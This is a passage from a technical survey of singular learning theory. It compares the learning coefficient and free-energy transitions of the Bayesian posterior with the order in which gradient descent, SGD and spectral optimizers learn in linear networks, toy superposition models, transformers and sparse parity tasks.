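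Rescaling leaves λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove this for any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near a given point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The volume V(ε) of near-optimal weights therefore keeps the same powers of ε and log(1/ε), so λ and m stay the same. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* states the analogous result for real analytic changes of coordinates.

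In that 2026 note, the factor by which volumes change becomes part of the prior density, where it can affect only the bounded terms of the free energy.

This invariance does not make λ independent of how one writes the model, because some changes of variables have no smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues give an example with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here λ is 1/2 for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂, even if f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the model used a weight p instead of w⁸, λ would be 1/2 for both. A small λ therefore means only that a solution is simple for a particular model to represent.

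Other optimizers depend on the coordinates differently. Adam, for example, scales the step for each weight separately, and this scaling does not respect the continuous symmetries of the loss (Shirodkar, 2026, *Dead Directions*).

### Saddles have no learning coefficient

The rank-by-rank comparison has a gap because λ is defined only at a minimum, but for a rank-four target the rank-one solution is a saddle. In the network with two weights and a positive target s, about half of the weights near the origin have a lower loss than the origin. These weights count as near-optimal however small the tolerance is, so their volume never shrinks to zero.

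The values 6, 7, 7.5 and 8 therefore apply to targets of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Using them for the saddles of a rank-four target is a heuristic. It is most plausible when the missing modes are too weak to detect in n samples, because the data then look much like data from a lower-rank target.

Levine lists finding a proper replacement as an open problem. One candidate he mentions is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The hope is that the exponent of this volume rises from one saddle to the next while the loss falls.

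For two-layer linear networks, a short calculation shows that this candidate does not distinguish between the saddles. In the two-weight network, the loss near the origin differs from its value at the origin by about s·uv. The weights with |s·uv| < ε fill an area of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent of ε is 1. At the minimum the exponent is ½, so it falls during training.

In larger two-layer networks, the exponent is 1 at every saddle. The weights with the same loss as the saddle form a surface with one dimension less than weight space. The weights whose loss is within ε of that value form a layer around this surface, with a volume of order ε, apart from a possible logarithm. For a full-rank 4 × 4 target and four hidden units, the exponent is 1 at each of the four saddles along the staircase and 8 at the minimum where it ends.

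Levine also suggests running the sampling estimator of λ along a simulated staircase. Lau and colleagues warn that the estimate can become negative away from a minimum, when the samples drift towards lower loss, so the results would need careful interpretation.

Comparing networks of different widths avoids the saddles. In a network with exactly k hidden units, the best rank-k solution is a true minimum. If the singular values are distinct, the loss curves upwards in every direction that changes the matrix, so λ is half the dimension of the set of rank-k matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, λ is 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 for k = 0 to 4. The critical sample sizes for modes of strength 0.1 and 0.05 are then about 6,100 and 19,800, four to six times the earlier estimates, but the order is the same.

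This comparison can also skip a rank. Suppose the two strongest modes have strengths 0.1 and 0.09, and the others are negligible. The rank-two solution overtakes the zero solution at about 5,740 samples, while the rank-one solution would need about 6,100 to do so, so rank one is never the most probable. Gradient flow still pauses at the rank-one solution if the starting weights are small enough.

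Statisticians estimating an unknown rank face a related difficulty, because λ depends on the true rank as well as on the width of the model. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, give an example with five outputs and three inputs. For a model of rank three, λ ranges from 4.5 if the target is zero to 7.5 if it has rank three. Choosing the right penalty therefore requires already knowing the true rank. Estimating the target first doesn't help, because λ jumps when the rank changes and an estimate from noisy data almost always has full rank.

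Their singular Bayesian information criterion averages over the possible true ranks:

1. Start with the smallest model, whose penalty is known.
2. For the next model, calculate the approximate probability of the data under each true rank that the model allows.
3. Average these values, giving each rank a weight proportional to the approximate posterior probability of the model with that rank.
4. The new model's own probability appears on both sides of the resulting equation. Solve this quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution, and go on to the next model.

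The resulting penalty is never larger than the one in the ordinary Bayesian information criterion, which is half the model's dimension times log n and tends to lead to ranks that are too small. The method compares models of different ranks without a value of λ at a saddle. It does not assign a free energy to the saddles inside one wide network, so it does not directly predict where training pauses.

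### Samples and training steps

Even when the two orders agree, one runs over samples and the other over training time. The next table compares the time at which gradient flow learns a mode, for a two-layer network with ρ = 10⁻⁸, with the critical sample size for Δλ = 1:

| Strength of the mode | Training time | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 1,460 |
| 0.05 | 184 | 7,090 |
| 0.025 | 368 | 33,300 |

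Halving the strength doubles the training time but multiplies the number of samples by almost five. Letting n grow like the square of the training time would roughly align the two scales, but the conversion would depend on the starting scale ρ, which has no counterpart in the posterior. Squaring ρ doubles every training time in the table and leaves the sample sizes unchanged.

The difference also matters for a single data set. With 500 samples, a mode of strength 0.1 lowers the first term of the free energy by 2.5 but adds about 6.2 to the complexity term, so the zero solution has the lower free energy. Gradient flow on the same samples would eventually learn all four modes of the target matrix estimated from them. With unit noise, each entry of that matrix has an error of about 0.045. A 4 × 4 matrix of such errors typically has a largest singular value of about 0.13, so the first mode that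 training learns could be mostly noise.

Elliott and colleagues nevertheless use the posterior's order to predict the order of training in reinforcement learning, where a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards. Based on the free energy formula, they propose, as a hypothesis to test, that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. Regret measures how far a policy's rewards fall short of the best possible. The same reasoning would predict the right order for a linear network with white inputs, but the wrong order for A and B in their original units.

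## Do training transitions follow Bayesian ones?

Chen and colleagues compared training transitions with Bayesian ones in a network small enough that they could both train it and sample from its posterior. They used a version of the toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. Their network has to reconstruct six features after passing them through two hidden units.

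### Six features in two dimensions

Each input contains only one feature. It is equally likely to be any of the six, and its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature i has strength x, the output for feature j is x times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus the bias bⱼ, or zero if this sum is negative. The loss is the average squared error.

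Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with zero biases, store four features perfectly. Perpendicular arrows have a dot product of zero, and ReLU removes the negative output that opposite arrows would produce. With five or six arrows, neighbours are less than 90 degrees apart, so each feature also produces output for its neighbours. Negative biases suppress most of this output. In the hexagon, every arrow has length 1.32 and every bias is −0.62. A feature of strength 1 then comes out as 1.13, and each of its two neighbours as 0.25 instead of zero.

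Chen and colleagues proved that several such regular polygons, called k-gons, are critical points of the loss. A feature without an arrow has either a negative bias, in which case the network ignores it and outputs zero, or a bias of 1/12, in which case the network always outputs the feature's average value. A large negative bias can also switch off a corner of a 4-gon. Five of the resulting critical points are:

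| Critical point | Stored | Averaged | Ignored | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon with one corner off | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.153 | about 4.1 |
| 4-gon | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.104 | about 5.8 |
| 5-gon | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.069 | 7 |
| 5-gon with average | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The values of λ for the 4-gons are estimates, and the others are exact. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss. At the 6-gon, the other 17 directions all raise the loss, so λ is 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary slightly without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions that raise it, so λ is 14/2 = 7. Both points are local minima, so λ has its proper meaning there, unlike at the saddles of a linear network.

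### The posterior moves from five features to six

The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon by 0.02055, but its λ is higher by 1.5. Chen and colleagues predicted the critical sample size from

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, a standard Gaussian that favours small weights. The 6-gon needs larger weights, so its prior density is about 16 times lower. Without this constant, the predicted transition would come at about 445 samples. The free energy also contains other bounded terms, which the prediction leaves out.

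To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew ten data sets of each size and sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. They classified each sampled network by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon when the data sets had between 600 and 700 samples. The classification became unreliable below 400 samples, and at 4,000 most of the walks got stuck near one solution. With five features instead of six, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, also as predicted.

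The close match in sample size calls for some caution because the likelihood, as written in the paper, contains half the squared error, while the losses in the prediction use the whole squared error. Including the half would move the predicted transition to about 1,320 samples. The experiment therefore supports the order of the two solutions more firmly than the exact sample size.

### Training stops at the same polygons

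Chen and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent 30 times on 1,000 examples, starting each run close to a 4-gon with a little random noise. About a quarter of the runs moved from one critical point to another. The longest path went through the first four rows of the table. At each transition, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. In another 400 runs, which started from posterior samples for n = 100, the losses at the plateaus again matched those of known critical points.

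Starting training near 4-gons made transitions easier to observe, but these starting points differ from the small random weights that produce the staircases in linear networks. The runs therefore show where training goes from a poor solution, and give little evidence about which solution it would find first.

No run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the main transition in the posterior. A likely reason is that training can get stuck at the 5-gon with average. Chen and colleagues showed that the loss there curves upwards in every direction except the one that rotates the arrows. Gradient flow cannot leave such a point. Stochastic gradient descent would need enough noise to climb out, but this barrier does not affect the posterior.

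### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that the transitions seen in training have Bayesian antecedents. If training moves from solution α to solution β, there should be a sample size at which the posterior's preference also switches from α to β. The hypothesis allows Bayesian transitions that never occur in training, such as the one from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The argument for it has four premises:

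1. Training pauses near α and then near β, and each is the dominant solution in its own region of weight space.
2. β has a lower loss than α.
3. β has a higher λ than α.
4. The two free energies become equal at a sample size large enough for Watanabe's formula to describe the posterior.

Under these premises, α is more probable under the posterior for small n, and β is more probable for large n. But a third solution may be more probable than both. For example, the formula predicts that the 5-gon with average becomes more probable than the plain 5-gon at about 1,600 samples. By then, the 6-gon is over a hundred million times as probable as either.

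Training also made this move with only 1,000 examples, although by the formula the plain 5-gon is still about 30 times as probable as the configuration that replaced it. The move has an antecedent, but the posterior for the actual training set does not favour it.

Chen and colleagues could not establish a Bayesian antecedent for two of the observed transitions. Both start from a 4-gon with three corners off and end at one with two corners off. The estimates of λ rise from 1.90 to 2.10 in one and from 1.62 to 1.69 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.0, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. If the estimates are right, the Bayesian transitions occur at about 23 and 14 samples. A formula for large n is not reliable at such small sample sizes, and the fourth premise fails even if the third holds.

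The estimates are least reliable at these high-loss points, where the sampler can drift to a solution with lower loss. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the sampler's step size separately for groups of critical points and discarding runs that drifted too far. They could not do this during training, because they did not know in advance which solutions a run would visit. The loss also has different second derivatives on different sides of the 4-gons, so a single λ may not describe them well.

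Even where the estimates of λ are good, a rising λ and falling loss do not distinguish the Bayesian hypothesis from the dynamical explanation, which also predicts both in linear networks.

The hypothesis can also hold when training and the posterior go through their transitions in different orders. In the diagonal network with inputs A and B, training activates A first, while the posterior adds B first as the sample size grows. Both training steps still have antecedents, because each input becomes worth adding at some sample size.

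A stricter test would require the critical sample sizes to rise along the training path. Chen and colleagues showed that, ignoring constants, this happens only if each transition removes less loss per unit of added λ than the one before. Along the longest path in the toy model, these ratios are roughly 0.029, 0.029 and 0.005. They fit the requirement, though the first two are too close to rank given the errors in λ.

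### Stages in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated λ briefly levelled off. For the language model, they found:

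| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer sequences |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | to attend to the previous token |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | to continue patterns seen earlier in the text |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | no clear change found |

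The first two stages fit the Bayesian pattern well. In the third, both the loss and λ fell. If the start and end of this stage were two solutions in the sense of the hypothesis, then, ignoring constants, the later one would have the lower free energy at every sample size. The posterior would never have preferred the earlier one, so this step would have no Bayesian antecedent. The regression model had two such stages, in which λ fell by 12 and 44. Many of its weights collapsed towards zero at the same time, which may explain part of the fall in λ.

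The stricter test also fails in the language model's last stage, where the loss fell by about 0.19 per unit of λ, compared with 0.05 in the second stage. But these are not clean counterexamples, because a point where the estimated λ levels off need not be a critical point of the loss, and λ strictly applies only at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues note that neither the usual account of saddle-to-saddle learning nor the standard example of a Bayesian transition explains the stages with falling λ.

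### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction about policies in an 11 × 11 grid where a simulated mouse has to find cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

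Across 25 networks, the average estimates of λ for these three policies were 28, 126 and 329. Regret fell sharply at each transition as λ rose, a pattern Elliott and colleagues describe as opposing staircases. The increases in λ are much larger than the spread between networks, so later policies clearly have higher λ in this task. Within the final stage, however, λ slowly declined in every run while the policy hardly changed.

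The networks skipped the middle policy under some training settings. This does not by itself count against the Bayesian account, because the posterior can also skip a solution. Given the average values of λ, and ignoring constants, the middle policy is the most probable at some sample size only if the first transition removes at least 0.48 times as much regret as the second. The grid is small enough to calculate regret exactly, so one can check whether the settings in which networks skip the policy are those that fall below this threshold. This would be a stricter test of the theory than the rise in λ alone.

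Reinforcement learning also makes it easier to relate training time to sample size, because the network collects new episodes as it trains, whereas the linear networks above trained on a fixed target. Elliott and colleagues use the number of episodes seen so far as the sample size n.

### Correlation and cause

When a network builds a new structure, more of its weights usually start to matter, so the estimated λ can rise whatever caused the structure to form. This makes λ useful for detecting changes that are hard to see in the loss, but a rise in λ doesn't establish that the network moved to the new solution because the posterior favoured it.

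Hoogland and colleagues used λ to define the stages in their transformer experiments, so its changes between stage boundaries are not independent evidence. The evidence comes from other measurements, such as attention patterns, that changed in the same periods. The researchers call these results suggestive and leave establishing a causal link to future work.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words and later those of five-word sequences. The order was the same across models, though the timing varied. This suggests that the order depends mainly on the structure of language. Both explanations take this structure into account, because the data determine both how fast a pattern grows and how much it improves the fit.

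Changing the starting weights can help distinguish between the explanations, because the posterior does not depend on them. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* applies this test to a transformer that learns to predict line breaks by tracking the number of characters in a line. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss temporarily curved downwards in one direction, as expected near a saddle. Smaller starting weights made the transition slower. The posterior could still favour the structure the network learned, but it cannot explain why the starting scale changed the speed of the transition.

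## What gradient noise and the optimizer do to the order

Most of the theory so far describes gradient flow, which has no randomness. In practice, networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adds noise to every step because it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. This noise matters for the Bayesian explanation because the right kind of noise would make training sample from the posterior.

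### When noise turns training into sampling

Langevin dynamics adds random kicks of constant strength to gradient flow:

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dB

U is the function that the weights descend, dB is a random kick that is equally strong in every direction, and T is the temperature. After long enough, the probability of finding the weights in a region is proportional to the integral of e^(−U/T) over that region. This distribution is the posterior for n samples if T = 1/n and U is the loss L minus (1/n) log φ, where φ is the prior. Then e^(−U/T) equals φ·e^(−nL), and more data corresponds to a lower temperature.

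Even this perfect sampler, which matches the posterior only in the long run, would usually start out in the dynamical order. In the diagonal network with inputs A and B, gradient flow activates A first, but the posterior gives B alone more probability than A alone. If n is 10,000, the outputs have unit noise, and all weights start at zero, the sampler's noise first pushes the weights to a size of roughly 1/√n. They then grow exponentially, at rate 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so A typically activates at about time 2.5 and B at about 3.6.

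A single run would follow the Bayesian order only if the temperature started high and fell slowly enough for the weights to stay in equilibrium. The equivalent sample size, 1/T, would then grow during training, and the network would add B before A.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD with a constant learning rate η and batch size b comes close to sampling the posterior. They assume small steps, Gaussian noise with the same covariance C everywhere, and a loss that is a quadratic bowl around its minimum. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

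ΣH + HΣ = (η/b)·C

where H is the Hessian of the loss. If the noise has variance c in every direction, the solution is Σ = (ηc/2b)·H⁻¹. The posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n, so the two match when η = 2b/(nc). With 10,000 samples, batches of 100 and c = 1, the matching learning rate is 0.02.

Real gradient noise is rarely equal in all directions. If a statistical model is correct, C roughly equals H near the optimum, and the equation gives Σ = (η/2b)·I. SGD then spreads equally in every direction, whereas the posterior spreads ten times as far along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Mandt and colleagues show that multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of C⁻¹ corrects this mismatch.

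The quadratic assumption is harder to repair. In a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2, so the assumption excludes the cases that singular learning theory was developed to handle. Mandt and colleagues also point out that the assumptions often fail while SGD is still approaching the optimum. The staircase occurs during this approach.

### Noise that follows the growth of each mode

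Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derived what the noise does to each mode. They assume balanced and aligned weights, white Gaussian inputs and fresh examples at every step. For a mode of strength w and target strength s in a network with N layers, the noiseless mode equation gains a small correction and a random term √D dB, with

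D = (η/b)·N²·(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w^(4 − 4/N)

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, meaning random errors in the desired outputs. Without label noise, D is zero when the mode is absent and when the network has fully learned it. It peaks in between, at half the mode's final strength with two layers and at 60% with four. With enough label noise, this peak disappears. In a simulated four-layer network, the predicted peaks matched the times when the modes rose, so the gradient noise carries information about which mode the network is currently learning.

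The formula also suggests why noise doesn't change the order. Without label noise, D is exactly 2η/b times the square of the speed at which the mode would grow without gradient noise. Apart from small corrections, the noise therefore only shifts each mode ahead or behind in time along its noise-free curve. By time t, this timing error is typically √(2ηt/b), which is 0.1 for η = 0.01, b = 10 and t = 5. In the usual example with singular values 3, 2 and 1 and a start of 0.0001, the modes rise more than 0.7 units of time apart, so an error of 0.1 would almost never swap them.

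Like full-batch gradient descent, SGD can't move a linear network off the saddle at the origin. When all the weights are zero, every example's gradient is zero, so every batch's gradient is zero too. Langevin noise would move the weights away from zero, but SGD needs nonzero starting weights, and their size still affects how long the first plateau lasts.

In an experiment with a six-layer network and five modes, Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD learned the modes in decreasing order of strength, as gradient descent did, but more slowly. Their continuous equation predicts the order better than the timing. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation took about 30.

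Without label noise, each mode finishes training exactly at its target strength, as under gradient flow. Label noise keeps the strength fluctuating, with an approximately Gaussian distribution. For two layers, the variance is (η/b)σ²s, so a mode of strength 3 has three times the variance of a mode of strength 1. The posterior gives both modes the same variance, about σ²/n, so no single learning rate can match it for both, even in this simple network. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the fluctuations are temporary and that the distribution eventually collapses to a point.

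### Jumps that only lower the rank

Noise can have a much larger effect when training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Consider one mode in a three-layer network with the same weight a in each layer:

½(s − a³)² + 3μa²

For small a, the target pulls the weight up with strength 3sa², while the penalty pulls it down with strength 6μa. With s = 1 and μ = 0.1, the penalty is stronger whenever a is below about 0.2, and the mode shrinks to zero. In a two-layer network, both pulls are proportional to a, so weight decay suppresses only modes weaker than 2μ. With three or more layers, a mode is always stable at zero, and the loss can have separate local minima of different ranks.

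*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) studies how SGD moves between these minima in matrix completion, where each step uses one randomly chosen known entry. It proves that for small enough weight decay and learning rates, SGD can jump from any minimum to one of lower rank, but has zero probability of jumping back.

A jump down happens when SGD, by chance, draws entries from only a few columns for so long that weight decay erases what the network has stored about the others. A jump up would require a tiny mode to grow. But as a mode gets smaller, the pull from any single entry weakens faster than the pull of weight decay, so below some size the mode shrinks at every step, whichever entries SGD draws.

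Langevin noise would allow jumps in both directions and favour minima with lower loss. A Gaussian prior on the weights corresponds to this kind of penalty, so Langevin sampling from the posterior descends the same function as SGD does here, and only the noise differs. Given enough data, the posterior would concentrate on matrices of the true rank, whereas SGD would eventually end at rank one or zero whatever the true rank is. Running SGD for longer therefore doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the posterior.

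Wang and Jacot say that the wait for a jump can be extremely long, and they needed strong weight decay and large learning rates to observe any. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network on three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, with values 1, 0.25 and 1, so the matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is 4. The network jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. In a harder version, where the missing entry had to be 10, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. The proof also assumes that SGD can draw the same entry repeatedly. Ordinary training uses each example once per pass, so a long enough run of similar draws may never occur.

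These jumps explain how a network could lose surplus rank after it has fitted the data. The theorem does not imply that the network drops its modes one by one in order of strength, as it would if the staircase ran in reverse.

### An optimizer that finishes weak modes first

Changing the optimizer affects the order more directly than adding noise does. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon, keeps the singular directions of each weight matrix's gradient but sets every nonzero singular value to one. A mode with a large gradient then grows no faster than one with a small gradient.

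*To Use or not to Use Muon* works this out for two-layer linear networks with white inputs and aligned starting weights near zero. Each mode's weight grows at rate one in both layers, so its strength is min(t², s), and the network finishes learning it at time √s. For the usual example, this reverses the order in which modes are completed:

| Singular value | Gradient flow from 10⁻⁴: half learned at | Spectral gradient flow: fully learned at |
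|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.00 |

The two columns measure time differently, so only the order within each is comparable. Under spectral descent, all three modes have strength 1 at time 1. This is the full strength of the weakest mode, but the other two still have further to grow. The network's matrix has full rank almost from the start, so the network never goes through a stage where it computes a rank-one solution.

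The choice of optimizer also changed the final solution in a toy multimodal task. The task was to map each of four items to a fixed output vector. Seven input domains each encoded the items differently, seven output domains each had their own decoder, and every signal passed through a shared 64 × 64 hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains. SGD and spectral descent both fitted these pairs perfectly, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports that only SGD also got the untrained pairs right. SGD's hidden layer had an approximate rank of four, one dimension per item, while spectral descent produced a hidden layer of much higher effective rank and apparently memorized the trained pairs.

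The likely reason is that a shared direction in the hidden layer receives gradients from every pair that uses it, so under SGD it outgrows directions used by only one pair. Spectral descent removes this advantage by equalizing the growth rates.

Linear attention shows that the order doesn't always reverse. On the task of learning regression in context, gradient flow learns one head at a time. If the heads start at equal size, the wait for an input component of variance v is proportional to 1/v². Spectral descent grows all the heads together, and for long sequences each finishes after a time proportional to v^(−1/3). For variances 8 and 1, the wait under gradient flow is 64 times as long for the component with variance 1, while under spectral descent that component takes only twice as long to finish. The component with the larger variance still finishes first under spectral descent, because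 its final coefficient is smaller. The proof assumes aligned starting weights and as many heads as components, but the heads also grow together in simulations without these assumptions.

An experiment with the full Muon optimizer gave a similar result to the experiment with shared representations. Two-layer softmax transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD also predicted sequences with steps of −2 nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did not.

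The gradual order isn't always an advantage, because SGD learns the strongest feature first, and that may not be the one that generalizes. When each digit image also contained a single pixel that revealed the label, SGD relied on the handwriting for longer than Muon did if the pixel was dim. If the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and did worse than Muon on images without the pixel.

### What the optimizer argument establishes

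The posterior does not depend on the training method, so switching from gradient descent to spectral descent does not change the free energy of any region of weights. But the switch can reverse the order in which a linear network finishes learning its modes, so the free energy alone cannot determine that order.

The argument doesn't refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, which concerns moves between critical points. In this example, spectral descent doesn't pass near any intermediate critical points, so the hypothesis doesn't apply.

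The argument also applies to the end of training in the multimodal task, where the two optimizers reach different solutions. We can't tell which solution the posterior favours without knowing their learning coefficients. But it can't favour each over the other, so its prediction must be wrong for at least one optimizer.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the free energy is only meant to identify which phases exist and which are preferred, while the optimizer determines which of them training can reach and how fast. Similarly, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds do not noticeably turn into graphite because the change is far too slow. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) compares this to metallurgy, where engineers need one diagram for the stable phases of a metal and another for how long each change takes.

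The reply is coherent, but it leaves the posterior explaining much less of the order. Both explanations already include the critical points where training pauses, because these are properties of the loss. The posterior adds a preference among these points, which affects training only if the noise lets the network move to the preferred ones. Wang and Jacot's jumps go only one way, so even unlimited time wouldn't let the network reach a preferred point that required jumping back. To explain the order, the reply needs a theory of which points the network can reach and how quickly, and that theory must be testable separately from the outcomes it is meant to explain.

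### Adding access and speed to the Bayesian account

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a theory of access. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which regions with small λ have a lot of room but can also trap the weights. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady distribution proportional to e^(−γL/D), where γ is a constant that sets the strength of the gradient's pull and

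D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

The number d measures how quickly the weights spread, and ξ is the length scale at which one measures the diffusion. SGD then behaves like a posterior with an effective sample size of γ/D, which varies by region.

To test this, they trained many identical networks on a small two-class data set and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than an approximate posterior did. After they corrected for access, the two distributions nearly matched, with a divergence of 0.009.

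However, they chose ξ by checking which values made the theory fit the SGD results, and this choice determines whether a larger λ makes the distribution broader or narrower. With their value of 0.5, D rises from 1 to 4 as λ goes from d to 2d, but if ξ were 2, D would fall from 1 to ¼. They also approximated the posterior with a Langevin method. Mandt and colleagues showed for quadratic losses that this method overestimates the posterior's spread when the step size is constant. It would be much more convincing to fix ξ on one task and use it to predict the clusters on another.

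The theory also explains little about the staircase. It assumes that training has reached a local steady state, but a network on a plateau is still moving toward another solution. The effective sample size γ/D depends on the region, not on training time, so in this theory training longer isn't equivalent to having more data.

Dong proposes a theory of speed instead, based on nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to form. A capability in a language model appears when all the missing parts of a circuit, such as attention heads, line up in one random attempt. The rate is

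sites × attempts × drive × e^(−βK) − destruction

where the sites are places where the circuit could form, the drive depends on how much relevant data the network sees, and K is the number of missing parts. Each missing part multiplies the wait by e^β. Dong's estimates of β range from about 0.23 in public language models to at least 2.4 in one toy task, so a missing part can lengthen the wait by a quarter or more than tenfold. The theory doesn't predict β, which one has to measure for each system.

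Dong also tested whether any ordinary source of randomness in training counts as a temperature, meaning noise that is equally strong in all directions and independent of the current weights, as in Langevin dynamics. None of the six candidates qualified, including batch noise, the learning rate and dropout, which randomly switches off units. Only noise that Dong added artificially did. Batch noise differed in strength by a factor of 2.5 between networks on a plateau and networks that had formed the circuit.

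The rate law made one successful prediction in advance. In five models from the Pythia family, the ability to continue repeated patterns appeared after about 1.24 times as much training as a simpler attention pattern it builds on. Dong kept this ratio fixed and predicted when the ability would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were variants of Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, so they were not very different from the first five. But a model from another family, OLMo-1B, had almost the same ratio.

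The nucleation interpretation assumes that the weights explore their current region thoroughly before they escape from it. Dong states this assumption but does not prove it. The prediction itself requires only the measured ratio and the time at which the simpler pattern appears. It supports the claim that speed requires a separate theory, but it uses neither λ nor a comparison of free energies, so it gives no evidence that differences in posterior probability help determine when a capability forms.

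## Sparse parities and staircase functions: simple to state, slow to learn

A k-sparse parity is the product of k unknown coordinates out of d inputs, where every input is either 1 or −1. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares it to a light bulb controlled by k of many switches. Flipping any one of these k switches turns the bulb on or off, and flipping the others does nothing. The learner sees random switch settings and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to find the k switches. A few samples are enough to identify them, but gradient descent usually takes a very long time.

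### Twenty-five samples or several hundred thousand

With d = 51 and k = 4, there are 249,900 possible sets of four inputs. If the labels contain no errors, the parity of the true set matches every label. The parity of a wrong set matches each label with probability one half, because the product of two different parities is another parity, which is equally often 1 and −1. Each sample therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 25 samples, the expected number of wrong sets left is 249,899/2²⁵, or about 0.007, so a Bayesian learner that starts with equal probabilities for all sets would be almost certain of the right one. In general, it needs at most about k log₂ d samples, plus a few more.

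Gradient descent doesn't go through a list of sets, and a nearly correct set gives it no encouragement. A product of three of the right inputs and one wrong one predicts the label no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, calculated what the first gradient reveals. Their simplest example is a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with a loss of minus the label times the output. The average gradient for weight i is

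−E[y·xᵢ·h(x)]

where h(x) is 1 if the inputs add up to a positive number and 0 otherwise. If input i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If input i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. The gradient therefore measures how strongly a product of three or five inputs correlates with whether most of the 51 inputs are positive.

An exact formula gives a correlation of about 0.00115 for a relevant input and 0.00007 for an irrelevant one. Each sample contributes 0 half the time and otherwise 1 or −1, so an average over N samples fluctuates by about 0.7/√N. Reducing this noise to the size of the gap between the two correlations takes about 430,000 samples. In general, the gap shrinks like d^(−(k − 1)/2), so the required number of samples grows like d^(k − 1). For k = 4, doubling d multiplies the required number by eight, while the Bayesian learner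 needs only about four more samples.

In the terms of alternating gradient flows, a unit's utility for the parity is close to zero at the start.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak and colleagues found that many networks nevertheless learn sparse parities. They trained 15 configurations, mostly two-layer networks with different widths and activations, on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of d = 10, 20 or 30, with fresh samples at every step. In every setting, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of the random trials. Training time grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k, though the exponent was higher on larger problems. Most networks stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved abruptly.

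Such a curve probably does not come from random search, in which the weights wander until they happen upon the right set. Random search would sometimes succeed very early, but none of a million repeated runs did. The training time also depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the samples. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start kept growing in a way that it did not when the labels were random noise, so this measure shows the network's progress well before the accuracy does.

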